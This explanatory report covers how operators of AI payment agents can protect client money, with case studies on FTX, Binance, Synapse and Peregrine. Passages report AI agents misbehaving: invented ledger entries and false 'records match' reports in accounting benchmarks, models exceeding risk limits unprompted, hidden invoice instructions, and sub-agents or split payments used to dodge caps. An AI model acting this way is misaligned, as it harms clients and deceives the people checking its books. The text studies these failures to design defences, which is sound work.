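The broker adds up its credits, which are broadly what it owes customers and what it has raised by using their securities. It subtracts its debits, which are broadly what customers owe it on secured loans. If the credits are larger, it must keep the difference in a special bank account for the exclusive benefit of customers, in cash or in securities such as US government bonds:

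required reserve = credits − debits

Suppose Ana has 100 in uninvested cash at a broker, Ben has 200, and Chloe has borrowed 150 from the broker to buy shares. The broker has pledged some of Chloe's shares to a bank and borrowed 50 against them.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ana's cash | +100 |
| Ben's cash | +200 |
| Bank loan secured on Chloe's shares | +50 |
| Chloe's loan from the broker | −150 |
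| Required reserve | 200 |

If the broker closes, the 200 in the reserve and the 150 that Chloe repays cover the 350 owed to Ana, Ben and the bank. The broker cannot count Chloe's loan if it doubts she will repay it. Most large brokers must also reduce their total debits by a small percentage as a margin of safety. With a 2% reduction, Chloe's 150 counts as 147 and the reserve rises to 203.

Brokers used to do this calculation once a week, so customers' cash could build up for days before they added to the reserve. Since 30 June 2026, brokers with average total credits of $500 million or more have had to do it every business day. Even with daily calculations, an agent can trade thousands of times between one calculation and the next.

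A British investment firm with the same customers would keep all 300 of Ana's and Ben's cash in client accounts and would have to fund Chloe's loan with other money. The American rule makes lending cheaper, but it also makes the safety of the cash customers' money depend on the quality of the loans.

Futures brokers hold deposits, called margin, that back customers' bets on future prices. The Commodity Exchange Act and the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) require brokers to keep customers' funds apart from their own, but brokers may pool different customers' funds. The pool must always cover the full amount owed to every customer whose account is in credit, with no deduction for accounts that have fallen below zero.

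Customers' balances change with every price movement, so the broker keeps some of its own money in the pool as a buffer. If it owes customers 400 and adds 20, one customer can lose 15 more than they deposited and fail to pay, and the pool will still hold the 400 owed to the others. The broker can withdraw any excess, but withdrawing more than a quarter of it in a day requires a senior executive's approval and a notice to the regulator. The CFTC introduced this check after the broker MF Global used customers' money to meet its own needs in 2011.

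The futures buffer is probably the best model for an operator whose agent makes many small payments. Some of those payments will be wrong, and the operator can correct them at once from its own 20 instead of leaving Ana short during a dispute over who was at fault. The operator would need terms stating that clients have first claim on the buffer, since section 8.12 otherwise discourages mixing the operator's money with theirs.

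### One account or many

The regulations mostly let firms pool clients' money because pooling is cheaper and faster. An operator with 100,000 individual bank accounts has to open, monitor and check each one, while a pool needs one account and a ledger. If Ana owes Ben 10, the operator of a pool can move it with two ledger entries, at any hour and without a bank fee. With individual accounts, the same transfer is a bank payment, which may take time and cost money. A pool also makes it easier to place one large investment order for many clients and divide the result.

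Individual accounts limit mistakes. If the agent tries to pay Ben's bill of 150 from Ana's account, the payment fails because she has only 100, but the same payment would go through from a pooled account. Clients in a pool may also have to share a loss that began in another client's account, under rules that vary by regime. On some futures markets, the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, can use the whole pool to cover one customer's default if the broker cannot pay.

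European law requires brokers whose clients trade derivatives through a clearing house to offer both a pooled account and an individual one, and to publish the price and level of protection of each. American rules for cleared swaps, a type of derivative, use a compromise that traders call "legally segregated, operationally commingled". Customers' collateral is held in one account, but the clearing house knows each customer's share and may not use it to cover another customer's default. An operator of AI agents could offer something similar if its bank enforced each client's limit instead of relying on the operator's ledger.

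Some banks give each client a separate account number but hold the money in a single pooled balance. Even an account that is actually separate may protect a client less than they expect. When an investment firm fails, its client accounts are generally combined for distribution under CASS 7, including accounts the firm opened for particular clients. Accounts for particular clients help mainly if the bank fails.

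The case for pooling is weaker for digital tokens, because software can create a new wallet for each client instantly and at almost no cost. Transfers between wallets still carry network fees, and the operator has more keys to protect. If one program can sign for every wallet, a thief who controls that program can empty them all. In that case, separate wallets prevent the agent from confusing Ana's money with Ben's but add little protection against theft.

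### Limits on what the agent can spend

A language model is a poor place to keep a secret key, because the model may be tricked into revealing anything it can read. In a safer design, the agent can only request a payment, stating the payer, the recipient, the amount and the purpose. An ordinary program that the model cannot read or change holds the key, checks the request against fixed rules, and signs it if it complies. This program does not interpret free text, so instructions hidden in an invoice cannot make it break the rules. They can still lead the agent to request a bad payment that the rules allow, so the rules need to be chosen carefully.

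Developers of digital-token payment systems can write spending limits and caps on the speed of transfers into code, as Klungness and colleagues explain. Ana might allow 20 per payment and 40 per day. Without the daily cap, a faulty agent could empty her 100 in five payments within seconds. A pooled account needs these limits for each client as well as for the whole pool, because an overall cap of 200 a day would by itself let the agent spend all of Ana's and Chloe's money.

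Products are beginning to offer such controls. The crypto wallet company Trust Wallet released a kit that lets agents make transactions on more than 25 blockchains within rules the user sets, according to the OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). The limits should apply to the whole wallet rather than to each agent. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026) explains that an agent may start further agents that take instructions from it. If each new agent had its own allowance of 40, ten agents could spend 400.

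For large transfers, the operator can require approval from the client or from a second employee. A multi-signature wallet can enforce this by requiring, for example, two of three keys to sign. The client might hold one key, the operator another and an independent company the third. The agent can then prepare a transfer but cannot complete it alone. The operator also has to count related payments together, because otherwise an agent could avoid an approval threshold of 50 by sending 49 several times.

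Payment companies can also check automatically whether a transaction fits the user's original instructions, according to Freshfields. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides evidence for this check. The user cryptographically signs the scope of what the agent may do and then the final purchase, as Klungness and colleagues describe. No court has yet decided how much weight such a signature carries. The usual warning signs of fraud are less helpful with agents. Many payments in quick succession normally suggest a hijacked account, but Freshfields points out that a legitimate agent may produce the same pattern.

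Requiring approval for payments doesn't protect money if the approver sees false information. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after tampering with the web page on which its staff reviewed transfers, so that staff saw a routine transaction but signed a different one. The same weakness exists when an agent writes the summary that a client reads before approving a payment. The signing program should therefore show the client the recipient and amount directly, rather than rely on the agent's summary.

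### FTX and Celsius

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. FTX promised in its terms of service that customers kept title to their digital assets, but its software did not enforce that promise against Alameda Research, a trading firm also owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The system automatically closed an ordinary customer's positions if the losses grew too large, but Alameda's account could fall below zero without triggering this process. FTX's co-founder Gary Wang testified that Alameda's credit line eventually reached $65 billion.

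Any money Alameda withdrew beyond its own balance in effect came from other customers. Many customers had also sent their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

FTX had no spending limit that applied to every account, no outsider with the power to refuse exceptions, and no proper client bank account. A futures broker's daily calculation would have exposed the shortfall in customer funds, because one customer's negative balance does not reduce what the broker must hold for everyone else. The CFTC supervised LedgerX, the FTX group's American derivatives business, and LedgerX customers' funds remained intact. This is only suggestive evidence that such rules help, because LedgerX was much smaller and regulators also watched it more closely in other ways.

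An operator of AI agents could repeat FTX's mistake by changing one line in a settings file to exempt its own account from the signing program's rules. If an engineer can make that change, the rules don't protect clients. Changing a limit should therefore need at least as much approval as making a large payment.

Celsius, a company that paid interest on cryptocurrency deposits, failed in July 2022. About 600,000 accounts in its Earn programme contained roughly $4.2 billion of digital assets. Better software would not have given customers their property back, because the terms of use gave Celsius "all right and title" to those assets, including the right to sell or lend them. In January 2023 the bankruptcy judge, Martin Glenn, held that the assets belonged to Celsius, so the customers became unsecured creditors.

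Celsius also had a Custody programme, whose terms left title with the customer. Judge Glenn allowed some Custody customers to withdraw their assets while Earn customers were still waiting. The first legal step in segregating assets is to establish that the client owns them. Earn customers lacked that ownership, and no account name or key arrangement could replace it.

The Australian case about the farm growers suggests that an operator has a better argument that it is not a trustee if it describes each balance as a debt. But as Celsius shows, that description would also let the operator's creditors claim Ana's 100 if the operator failed.

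### The Binance theft and a mistaken tip

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They had spent five months preparing, according to the company's incident report, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that had been tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, held several interviews and sent a coding test that contained malware.

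On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers. In four minutes they drained 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five hot wallets (wallets connected to the internet), then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. The analysis company TRM estimated that the attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes, as reported in Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026).

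Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack, according to a cybersecurity expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The thieves might have reached the developers' machines another way. But an AI tool that can help someone reach those machines is part of the custody arrangement, even if it has no key and never makes a payment, so Binance needed to isolate it from the people and systems that could sign transfers.

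The more costly gap was at the signing service, where valid credentials were enough to send out billions. Any limits Binance had did not stop the transfers in time. An hourly cap on the total leaving the hot wallets, enforced by a separate system with separate credentials, would have reduced the loss even after the attackers had taken over everything else. Keeping more of the money offline would also have reduced it. Japanese law requires exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' crypto-assets in offline storage and to match the rest with assets of their own. This limits theft and provides a buffer similar to the futures broker's.

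Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Constantin reported that by 3 November investigators and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and that Binance had promised to cover all customer losses. Customers were therefore relying on Binance's wealth, and a smaller operator could not have made that promise.

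A much smaller loss resulted from a mistake rather than theft. On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, which had been running for less than three days, tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X. It instead sent everything it had, worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot, funded it with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes".

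A cap of $100 per transfer, checked outside the model, would have blocked the payment regardless of why the bot got the amount wrong. An instruction in plain language doesn't enforce a limit in this way. A small wallet used only for tips would have been nearly as effective as the cap. The bot was trading with its own funds and had no clients, but if it had been paying from a pool of clients' money, the $250,000 would have belonged to them.

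Investor insurance would not normally cover such a mistake. In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation pays brokerage customers up to $500,000 each, including at most $250,000 for cash, when a broker fails and assets are missing. It does not compensate a customer whose agent makes an unwanted trade at a solvent broker. Finder compared the terms of five platforms that offer AI trading agents, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

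## Records and reconciliation

A spending cap protects Ana only if the program enforcing it can identify which money is hers. In a pooled account, the program can do that only from the operator's ledger, so the safety of her money depends on the ledger's accuracy.

The ledger may show more money than the bank holds, in which case there won't be enough to pay everyone if all the clients withdraw at once. The total may also be right while the amounts recorded for individual clients are wrong. If the agent records Ana's deposit of 50 under Ben's name, the ledger and the bank still both show 400, so comparing totals won't reveal the mistake. Ana can find it in her statement, which is why an operator needs to send regular statements as well as check the total.

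Checking the total is the job of reconciliation, which means comparing the ledger with an outside record, usually the bank's, and explaining every difference.

### A daily reconciliation, step by step

A program can do most of this work. It picks a cut-off time, such as midnight, so that both records describe the same moment, and then follows five steps:

1. Add up what the ledger shows for each client, counting any overdrawn client as zero, as futures brokers must.
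2. Get the balance directly from the bank.
3. List the timing differences, which are payments that appear in one record and have not yet reached the other.
4. Match the remaining transactions one by one to find out what caused any gap that is left.
5. Cover any shortfall with the operator's own money.

Suppose the three clients' balances in the ledger still add up to 400, but the bank reports 250. The ledger already includes 30 that Ben has sent but the bank has not yet received, and it has deducted 30 for bills the bank has not paid.

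| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ledger total | 400 |
| Ben's deposit, still on its way | −30 |
| Bills the bank has not yet paid | +30 |
| Balance the bank should show | 400 |
| Balance the bank does show | 250 |
| Shortfall | 150 |

The timing differences cancel out, so they explain none of the gap. By evening the operator has found that 40 went on its own staff's wages, and it still cannot account for the other 110. It should pay in the full 150 anyway. British rules similarly require an investment firm with an unresolved difference to assume that the record showing the larger need for client money is correct, and to make up the difference itself. If the operator doesn't have 150, insolvency law has to settle who bears the loss.

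The operator should watch timing differences because a loss is easy to disguise as one. A bank transfer normally arrives within a day or two. If the operator still lists Ben's 30 as "on its way" two weeks later, it should treat the 30 as missing. It should also explain any surplus, since an extra 20 in the bank may be a deposit that nobody has credited to a client.

A daily check may be too infrequent for an agent that makes payments around the clock. If the bank supplies live balances, a program can run the first three steps every hour at very little cost.

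### Peregrine's forged bank statements

The second step is useless if the operator can alter the bank's figures before anyone compares them. Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, deceived its regulators in this way for almost 20 years. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, forged the bank statements with a scanner and image-editing software. When auditors from the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, wrote to the bank to confirm the balance, their letters went to a post office box that Wasendorf had rented, and he forged the replies.

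In 2012 the NFA began asking brokers to let it confirm balances electronically with their banks. Wasendorf gave in that July, and a few days later he attempted suicide, leaving a written confession. Peregrine had reported more than $200 million in an account that contained about $5 million. Customer funds were short by about $215 million, and a judge sentenced Wasendorf to 50 years in prison.

The NFA and the exchange company CME then set up a system in which banks report customer account balances every day and software compares them with the brokers' own reports. Rules that the CFTC adopted in 2013 also require banks that hold futures customers' money to let regulators view the accounts online.

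The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after it emerged that €1.9 billion, supposedly in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist. For several years its auditors had relied on documents from a trustee without checking directly with one of the banks.

The reconciliation program should read the balance through its own view-only connection to the bank, using a credential that neither the agent nor the payments staff can change. A statement that passes through the agent is weak evidence, because a language model can misread a figure or fabricate a convincing statement in seconds. The separate connection is fairly inexpensive for an operator to set up.

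### Synapse

Synapse Financial Technologies, a California company, connected money apps to banks. The apps dealt with customers, the banks held the deposits, and Synapse kept the ledger that linked them. At its peak, Synapse served about 120 companies and 2 million active users, according to PYMNTS's *Trustee Report Sheds New Light on Synapse Bankruptcy*.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024, hoping to sell its business for $9.7 million, but the sale fell through. In May, one of its banks, Evolve, told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze customers' accounts. NBC Los Angeles reported that more than 100,000 people could not access their savings.

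The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the American deposit insurer, as trustee to run the bankrupt company. Her *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024) describes how difficult it was to match the ledger with the money. Synapse often used several banks for the same app, so a customer's deposit might go into an account at one bank while another bank paid the customer's withdrawals. Each bank therefore saw only part of the customer's history, and money had to move between the banks to keep each supplied.

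Synapse had made reconciliation harder by moving many customers to a brokerage subsidiary, which transferred about $650 million out of Evolve to other banks over several months. The parent and the subsidiary shared one ledger database. Evolve believed it could reconcile the deposit accounts it held through the parent, but said it could not do so for the subsidiary's customers because it had only processed their payments.

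The ledger also contained accounts with negative balances. Synapse had assigned many of these to some banks and none to others. The banks did not know why, or whether the assignments were related to the cash each bank held. Another bank, Lineage, said it had discovered in autumn 2023 that Synapse had put about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account that secured Synapse's own obligations. Lineage moved the money into an account for the customers and later ended its relationship with Synapse.

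By 6 June 2024 the banks had compared their figures. Customers were owed about $265 million, but the banks held about $180 million, a shortfall of $85 million. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* gives later estimates of the shortfall, ranging from $65 million to $96 million.

AMG, one of the four banks, argued that the apps' own records were the best evidence of what customers were owed. Nearly all the apps had confirmed the balances on AMG's list, and AMG asked for permission to pay those customers in full. These confirmations suggest that many customers' balances in the ledger were roughly right. But an app and a middleman can agree on what a customer is owed without knowing which bank has the money, or whether any bank does.

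Synapse ran out of money and dismissed all its staff on 24 May, the day McWilliams was appointed, and Evolve found the ledger hard to interpret without them. McWilliams asked a forensic accounting firm for a quote but could not afford it. McWilliams also had to ask Amazon and the database company MongoDB to keep the records online even though Synapse could not pay.

Some of the banks later refused to supply reconciliation data voluntarily, according to *Synapse Financial Trustee Seeks to End Chapter 11 Case*. The banks eventually paid out most of the $219 million they had frozen, as PYMNTS's *Frozen Funds Still Unresolved as Synapse Bankruptcy Nears Conclusion* reported, but many customers received less than they expected. McWilliams concluded that the shortfall had existed before the bankruptcy but never established its exact size or source, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee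 Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

A daily reconciliation across all four banks would probably have exposed the gap while it was smaller and Synapse still had staff who could explain it. The case also shows why it helps to keep a copy of the ledger elsewhere. If an operator sends its bank a complete list of clients and balances every night, in a format outsiders can read, the bank can at least start paying people when the operator stops operating.

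### What regulators did about it

American deposit insurance did not help Synapse's customers, because it pays only when a bank fails and none of the banks had failed. Even when a bank fails, clients in a pooled account are insured individually only if the records show that the account is held for others and allow the insurer to work out each person's share.

In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*, a rule that would make banks responsible for records of who owns the money in pooled accounts from which customers can make payments. A bank could still leave the ledger to a company such as Synapse. But it would need continuous access to the records, a daily reconciliation and an annual independent check, as Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts* explains. The law firm expected higher costs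 for both banks and apps.

The proposal exempted accounts opened by registered stockbrokers and investment advisers. Synapse's subsidiary was a stockbroker, so the rule might not have applied to much of the money that went missing. An operator whose agent gives investment advice might also be exempt. The FDIC had not finished the proposal when its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, left office in January 2025, and an operator cannot treat it as binding law.

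In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead relied on the existing ban on unfair practices. It alleged that Synapse had broken the ban by failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to make sure they matched the banks' records. The Bureau could use the same theory, without a new rule, against the operator of an AI agent that offers consumers a financial service. But the Bureau made its allegation against Synapse more than a year after the accounts were frozen.

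Britain has gone further, with new FCA rules prompted by an average shortfall of 65% at failed payment and e-money firms. A shortfall of that size would leave Ana with 35 of her 100 before costs. The figure covers only failed firms, so it does not mean that a typical payment firm is short of money, but it suggests that poor records often stay hidden until a firm collapses.

Under those rules, CASS 15, the firms must reconcile at least once every business day, comparing what they should be holding for clients with what they do hold, and their own records with the bank's. They must correct any shortfall and notify the FCA if they cannot. The monthly return shows the FCA what each firm owes and holds. The yearly audit applies to firms that have held more than £100,000 of clients' funds. The rules don't require reconciliation on weekends or public holidays, when an agent can still spend money.

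### Can an AI agent keep the books?

An operator might have the agent that makes the payments also keep the books, since it already has the information about what each payment was for. The best-known early test of AI bookkeeping was AccountingBench, which the startup Penrose published in 2025. It had models close a year of a real software company's accounts month by month, and compared their results with an accountant's version of the same books.

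In Penrose's experiment, described in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later their errors built up until balances were more than 15% out, or about half a million dollars. A wrong entry in February becomes part of the opening balance for March, and the models struggled to go back and correct it.

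When their totals did not match the bank's, some models also brought in unrelated transactions or invented entries to close the gap. This is the worst kind of error for an operator with custody, because it removes the warning that reconciliation is meant to provide. If the agent in the example added a fictitious payment of 150 to the ledger, the books would balance at 250 and nobody would look for the missing money.

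The models that Penrose tested are now old. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones in July 2026 on 160 tasks that accountants had written, set in ten fictional companies. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation tasks. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. On 58% of the tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer in any attempt.

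These scores probably understate how well models handle routine bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks that earlier models had found difficult. Developers have also released stronger models since July. Penrose's most worrying result was that models let errors build up over a year. This test does not show whether newer models still do so, because each task starts from a fresh set of books.

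In one task, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A fiduciary who did that with a client's money would have spent it without authority. In another, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared two records of costs that a law firm had advanced for its clients. Both showed zero because someone had entered $23,500 of lawyers' fees in the wrong account. Muse Spark missed the error and reported that the records matched.

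*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines where models go wrong in accounting. The researchers gave six models bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements, and asked for accounting entries and a final balance sheet. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. But models often wrote better entries than their balance sheets suggested. When the researchers fed DeepSeek Chat's entries into an ordinary accounting program, the program produced the correct balance sheet 47% of the time, compared with 7% when the model added them up itself.

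Tumpati and colleagues then had the program show the model wherever its balance sheet didn't match its own entries, and gave it one chance to revise. Accuracy rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models they tested this way. But the models also became worse at reporting documents that contradicted each other, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 52 points on that measure. The feedback apparently encouraged them to make the numbers agree even when the correct answer was that the numbers could not be reconciled. The invented entries in AccountingBench look like a more extreme form of the same problem.

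None of the six was a leading model by late 2026, so the exact scores matter less than the division of labour they suggest. Ordinary software should add up balances and match payments by amount and reference number, because it does both exactly and costs almost nothing. A model is more useful for the few payments that don't match, where it can read an invoice and suggest what happened. Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI tools, but still checked the work, closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner without any loss of quality.

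### Separating payments from bookkeeping

A model should not both move the money and keep the records used to check the transfers, even if it makes no bookkeeping errors. Accountants call this separation of duties, and they adopted it because of how people behave. Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the record-keeping at the Singapore office of Barings, a British bank, and hid his losses in an account that his superiors did not examine. The losses had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed in 1995.

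There is some evidence that AI agents need the same restriction. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in simulated financial jobs with rules to obey and targets to meet. The models broke rules in 10% to 30% of their actions even when nobody asked or pressed them to. In one set of cases, the rule limited how much of a risky asset an agent could buy. All eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the limit, but two of them exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they were just given a target for returns. None of the tasks involved bookkeeping, and the models were not the newest. Still, an agent that has to keep its error rate low has an incentive to adjust the ledger.

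In a separated system, the agent requests a payment, and the signing program checks and sends it. A separate ledger program records the payment from the signed instruction, not from the agent's description of it. The reconciliation program reads the ledger and the bank's record but cannot change either. The agent can read the ledger to check what Ana can afford, but cannot write to it.

The agent can propose corrections to the ledger, but someone else has to approve them. The ledger program should add each correction as a new entry and leave the original entry in place, so that an auditor can see both. Logs of what the agent did and why are useful for investigating a breach, but they can't replace the ledger, which has to show what each client is owed.

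A second AI model is not a fully independent approver. Benchek and colleagues found that models from competing companies sometimes made identical mistakes. For example, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area in a new lease as the total for the whole company. Two models that fail in the same way would approve each other's errors, so corrections above a small amount should go to a person. The person only has to look at the exceptions, which limits the expense for very small operators.

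Separating duties does not stop fraud by the person in charge. Wasendorf owned Peregrine and could have overruled any employee who kept the books. The bank's record therefore has to be outside the operator's control, and someone else should be able to see it.

### Proof of reserves

Cryptocurrency companies have tried to let clients check the books themselves. In a "proof of reserves", the operator publishes evidence of the total it owes clients, lets each client confirm that their balance is included, and shows that it controls at least that many tokens.

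The usual method is a Merkle sum tree, which the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell suggested. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that nobody can realistically reproduce from different data. The operator makes an entry for each client from an account number, a random secret and a balance. It then joins the entries in pairs, adding the balances and hashing the codes and balances together, until only one entry, the root, is left.

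| Part of the tree | Made from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Left branch | Ana's entry (100) and Ben's entry (200) | 300 |
| Right branch | Chloe's entry (100) and an empty entry (0) | 100 |
| Root | Left and right branches | 400 |

The operator publishes the root's code and the total of 400. To let Ana check her balance, it sends her the code and amount for Ben's entry and for the right branch. She calculates her own entry, combines it with Ben's to get the left branch, and combines that with the right branch. If her result matches the published root, her 100 is in the total. If the operator had recorded only 60 for her, the codes would not match. Ana learns that another client has 200, but not that the client is Ben.

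Because every amount is part of the code, the operator can't change the total later without being detected. It could still try to lower the root to 250 by putting a fictitious client with −150 in the empty slot. With three clients, Ana would detect this because she would see a right branch of −50. In a tree with a million clients, larger positive balances would hide the negative entry from almost everyone. Newer systems therefore add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that no balance is negative but doesn't reveal the balances.

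The operator could also leave Chloe out and publish a total of 300. Only Chloe can detect this, and only if she checks. If each client checks with probability p and the operator omits k of them, the chance that at least one notices is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of clients check and the operator omits 100, the chance that someone will notice is about 63%. If 10% check, someone will almost certainly notice. These figures assume that the operator omits clients at random, but a dishonest operator would choose people who have not logged in for years. Clients' own software could improve the odds of detection by checking automatically every day.

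To prove it has the tokens, the operator signs a message with the keys to its wallets, and anyone can look up the balances on the blockchain. Clients still depend on the bank or an auditor to confirm the balance of a bank account.

A successful proof shows that the operator controlled 400 in tokens at one moment and that clients' recorded balances added up to no more than that. It does not show what else the operator owes. The tree lists only clients, so it would omit a loan secured by 150 of the tokens. If the operator failed, the lender might take its 150 and leave 250 for everyone else.

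The operator might also own only 250 tokens and borrow another 150 for the day. It could sign the message in the morning, pass the test and return the borrowed tokens in the afternoon. The blockchain would show the tokens arriving and leaving, but not that they were a loan. In March 2023 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, warned investors about both problems and said that such reports are not audits.

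Frequent proofs at unpredictable times make it more expensive for an operator to inflate its apparent holdings with borrowed tokens. To find a hidden loan, an auditor must be able to inspect the operator's contracts and ask its lenders directly, and a lender who is part of the deception may still lie.

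## Dividing the loss when mixed client money runs short

When reconciliation shows that a pool is 150 short, a careful operator pays in the difference. If the operator is bankrupt, somebody else has to bear the loss. A court first works out how much of the remaining money belongs to the clients, ahead of the operator's other creditors, and then divides that amount among the clients.

Judges use tracing for both steps. Tracing is the set of legal rules for following a client's property through mixtures and exchanges. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Vaughan & Ors v Barlow Clowes International Ltd & Ors* (1991), usually called *Barlow Clowes v Vaughan*, reviews most of the leading English cases. These cases concern solicitors, bankers and a failed investment company, but the rules depend on how money moved through an account, so they should apply the same way when an AI agent gives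 the payment orders.

### When the operator's own money is in the pool

In *Re Hallett's Estate* (1880), a solicitor had paid a client's money and some trust money into his personal bank account, then drawn on the account for his own expenses. The court presumed that he had acted honestly and had therefore spent his own money first. On that basis, enough remained to repay the client and the trust in full.

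Suppose the operator adds 60 of its own to the clients' 400 and then withdraws 60 for wages. Under *Hallett*, it has spent its own 60, and the 400 still in the account belongs to the clients. If it withdraws 100 instead, it has spent its own 60 and 40 of the clients' money.

Applied mechanically, this presumption would help a dishonest operator that bought shares with the first 60 and later wasted the remaining 400. The first 60 would count as the operator's own money, so the shares would be its own too, and the clients would have nothing. The court avoided this result in *Re Oatway; Hertslet v Oatway* (1903), where a trustee had bought shares with money from a mixed account and wasted the rest. The judge let the trust claim the shares regardless of the order of the withdrawals.

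*Roscoe v Winder* (1915) limits what clients can trace. The buyer of a business had put £455 that belonged to the seller into his own account. The balance fell to £25 before he paid in money from elsewhere, and it stood at £358 when he died. The seller could trace only £25, because no more than that could be left of the original £455. American courts call this the lowest intermediate balance test.

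This limit can still apply after an operator tops up a depleted account. If the balance drops to 25 on Tuesday and the operator pays in 375 on Wednesday, its other creditors can argue that the 375 is not the clients' money. The clients have a good answer if the operator paid it in to replace what they had lost. The operator should therefore pay any top-up into the designated client account and record its purpose at the time.

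### Three ways to share a loss

Under *Hallett* and *Oatway*, courts resolve doubts against the person who misused the money. That rule can't settle a dispute between Ana, Ben and Chloe, because none of them did anything wrong.

Suppose the pool starts empty. Ana pays in 100 and Ben pays in 200. A thief then takes 150, and nobody notices. Chloe pays in 100, the operator fails, and 250 is left to meet claims of 400.

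Under "first in, first out", the oldest deposits leave the account first, so the missing 150 is all of Ana's 100 and 50 of Ben's. Under proportional sharing, which lawyers call *pari passu*, everyone receives the same fraction of their claim, here 250/400 or 62.5%. Under the "rolling charge", each loss falls only on the clients with money in the pool at that moment. The pool held 300 when the thief took half of it, so Ana and Ben each lose half and Chloe loses nothing.

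| Method | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 0 | 150 | 100 |
| In proportion to claims | 62.5 | 125 | 62.5 |
| Rolling charge | 50 | 100 | 100 |

The first in, first out rule comes from *Clayton's Case* (1816), which concerned a single customer's bank account. Clayton banked with a partnership. One partner, Devaynes, died, and the bank failed the following year. Clayton wanted Devaynes's estate to repay the balance that was in the account when Devaynes died. The judge held that Clayton's later withdrawals had used up the oldest deposits first, so the bank had already repaid that balance. This is a sensible way to treat one customer's running account. Later judges extended it to accounts that mixed the money of unconnected people.

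### Barlow Clowes and the case for each method

About 11,000 people paid more than £100 million to Barlow Clowes International, mostly to invest in British government bonds. The company bought few bonds, invented most of its reported gains and spent some of the money on a yacht. The trial judge applied first in, first out to several of the bank accounts. By then, the government had compensated 98% of the investors and taken over their claims. It pursued an appeal because the judge's approach might have given most of the remaining money to a small group of late investors.

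The appeal succeeded. Lord Justice Woolf objected that first in, first out would make a client's recovery depend on chance. Some investors had paid through financial advisers who collected several clients' money before sending it on, so the date the company received a deposit had little to do with the person who made it. He borrowed a phrase from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1923 had criticised the method for dividing "a common misfortune" by a test unrelated to justice.

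Late investors have a better argument for first in, first out than this criticism suggests. Chloe's 100 is very probably still in the account, and proportional sharing takes 37.5 of it to reimburse Ana and Ben for a theft that happened before she joined. Lord Justice Dillon accepted that this seems unfair to investors like her.

The rolling charge meets both complaints because it spreads the loss from the theft evenly over everyone exposed to it and takes nothing from Chloe. The Ontario Court of Appeal preferred it in 1986, and Woolf thought it would produce the most just result. But nobody asked the English court to use it. In *Re Diplock* (1948) the Court of Appeal had already rejected a similar calculation because an active bank account would cause "the greatest difficulty and complication in practice". With 11,000 investors, Dillon thought the cost would be too high even with computers,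 so the court ordered proportional sharing.

English law still treats first in, first out as the starting point. Dillon considered it an established practice that his court could not discard. Woolf described it as a rule of convenience, which a court can set aside if applying it would be impractical, unjust or contrary to what the clients intended. Dillon also relied on the clients' intentions. He read the company's documents as describing a common fund, in which nobody expected the order of deposits to matter. An operator whose terms describe a single pool therefore makes proportional sharing more likely.

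Canadian courts use the rolling charge by default and turn to proportional sharing if the calculation is unworkable. In 2012, an Ontario judge used the rolling charge for investors in the failed Greyhawk fund after a receiver showed that the calculation was manageable.

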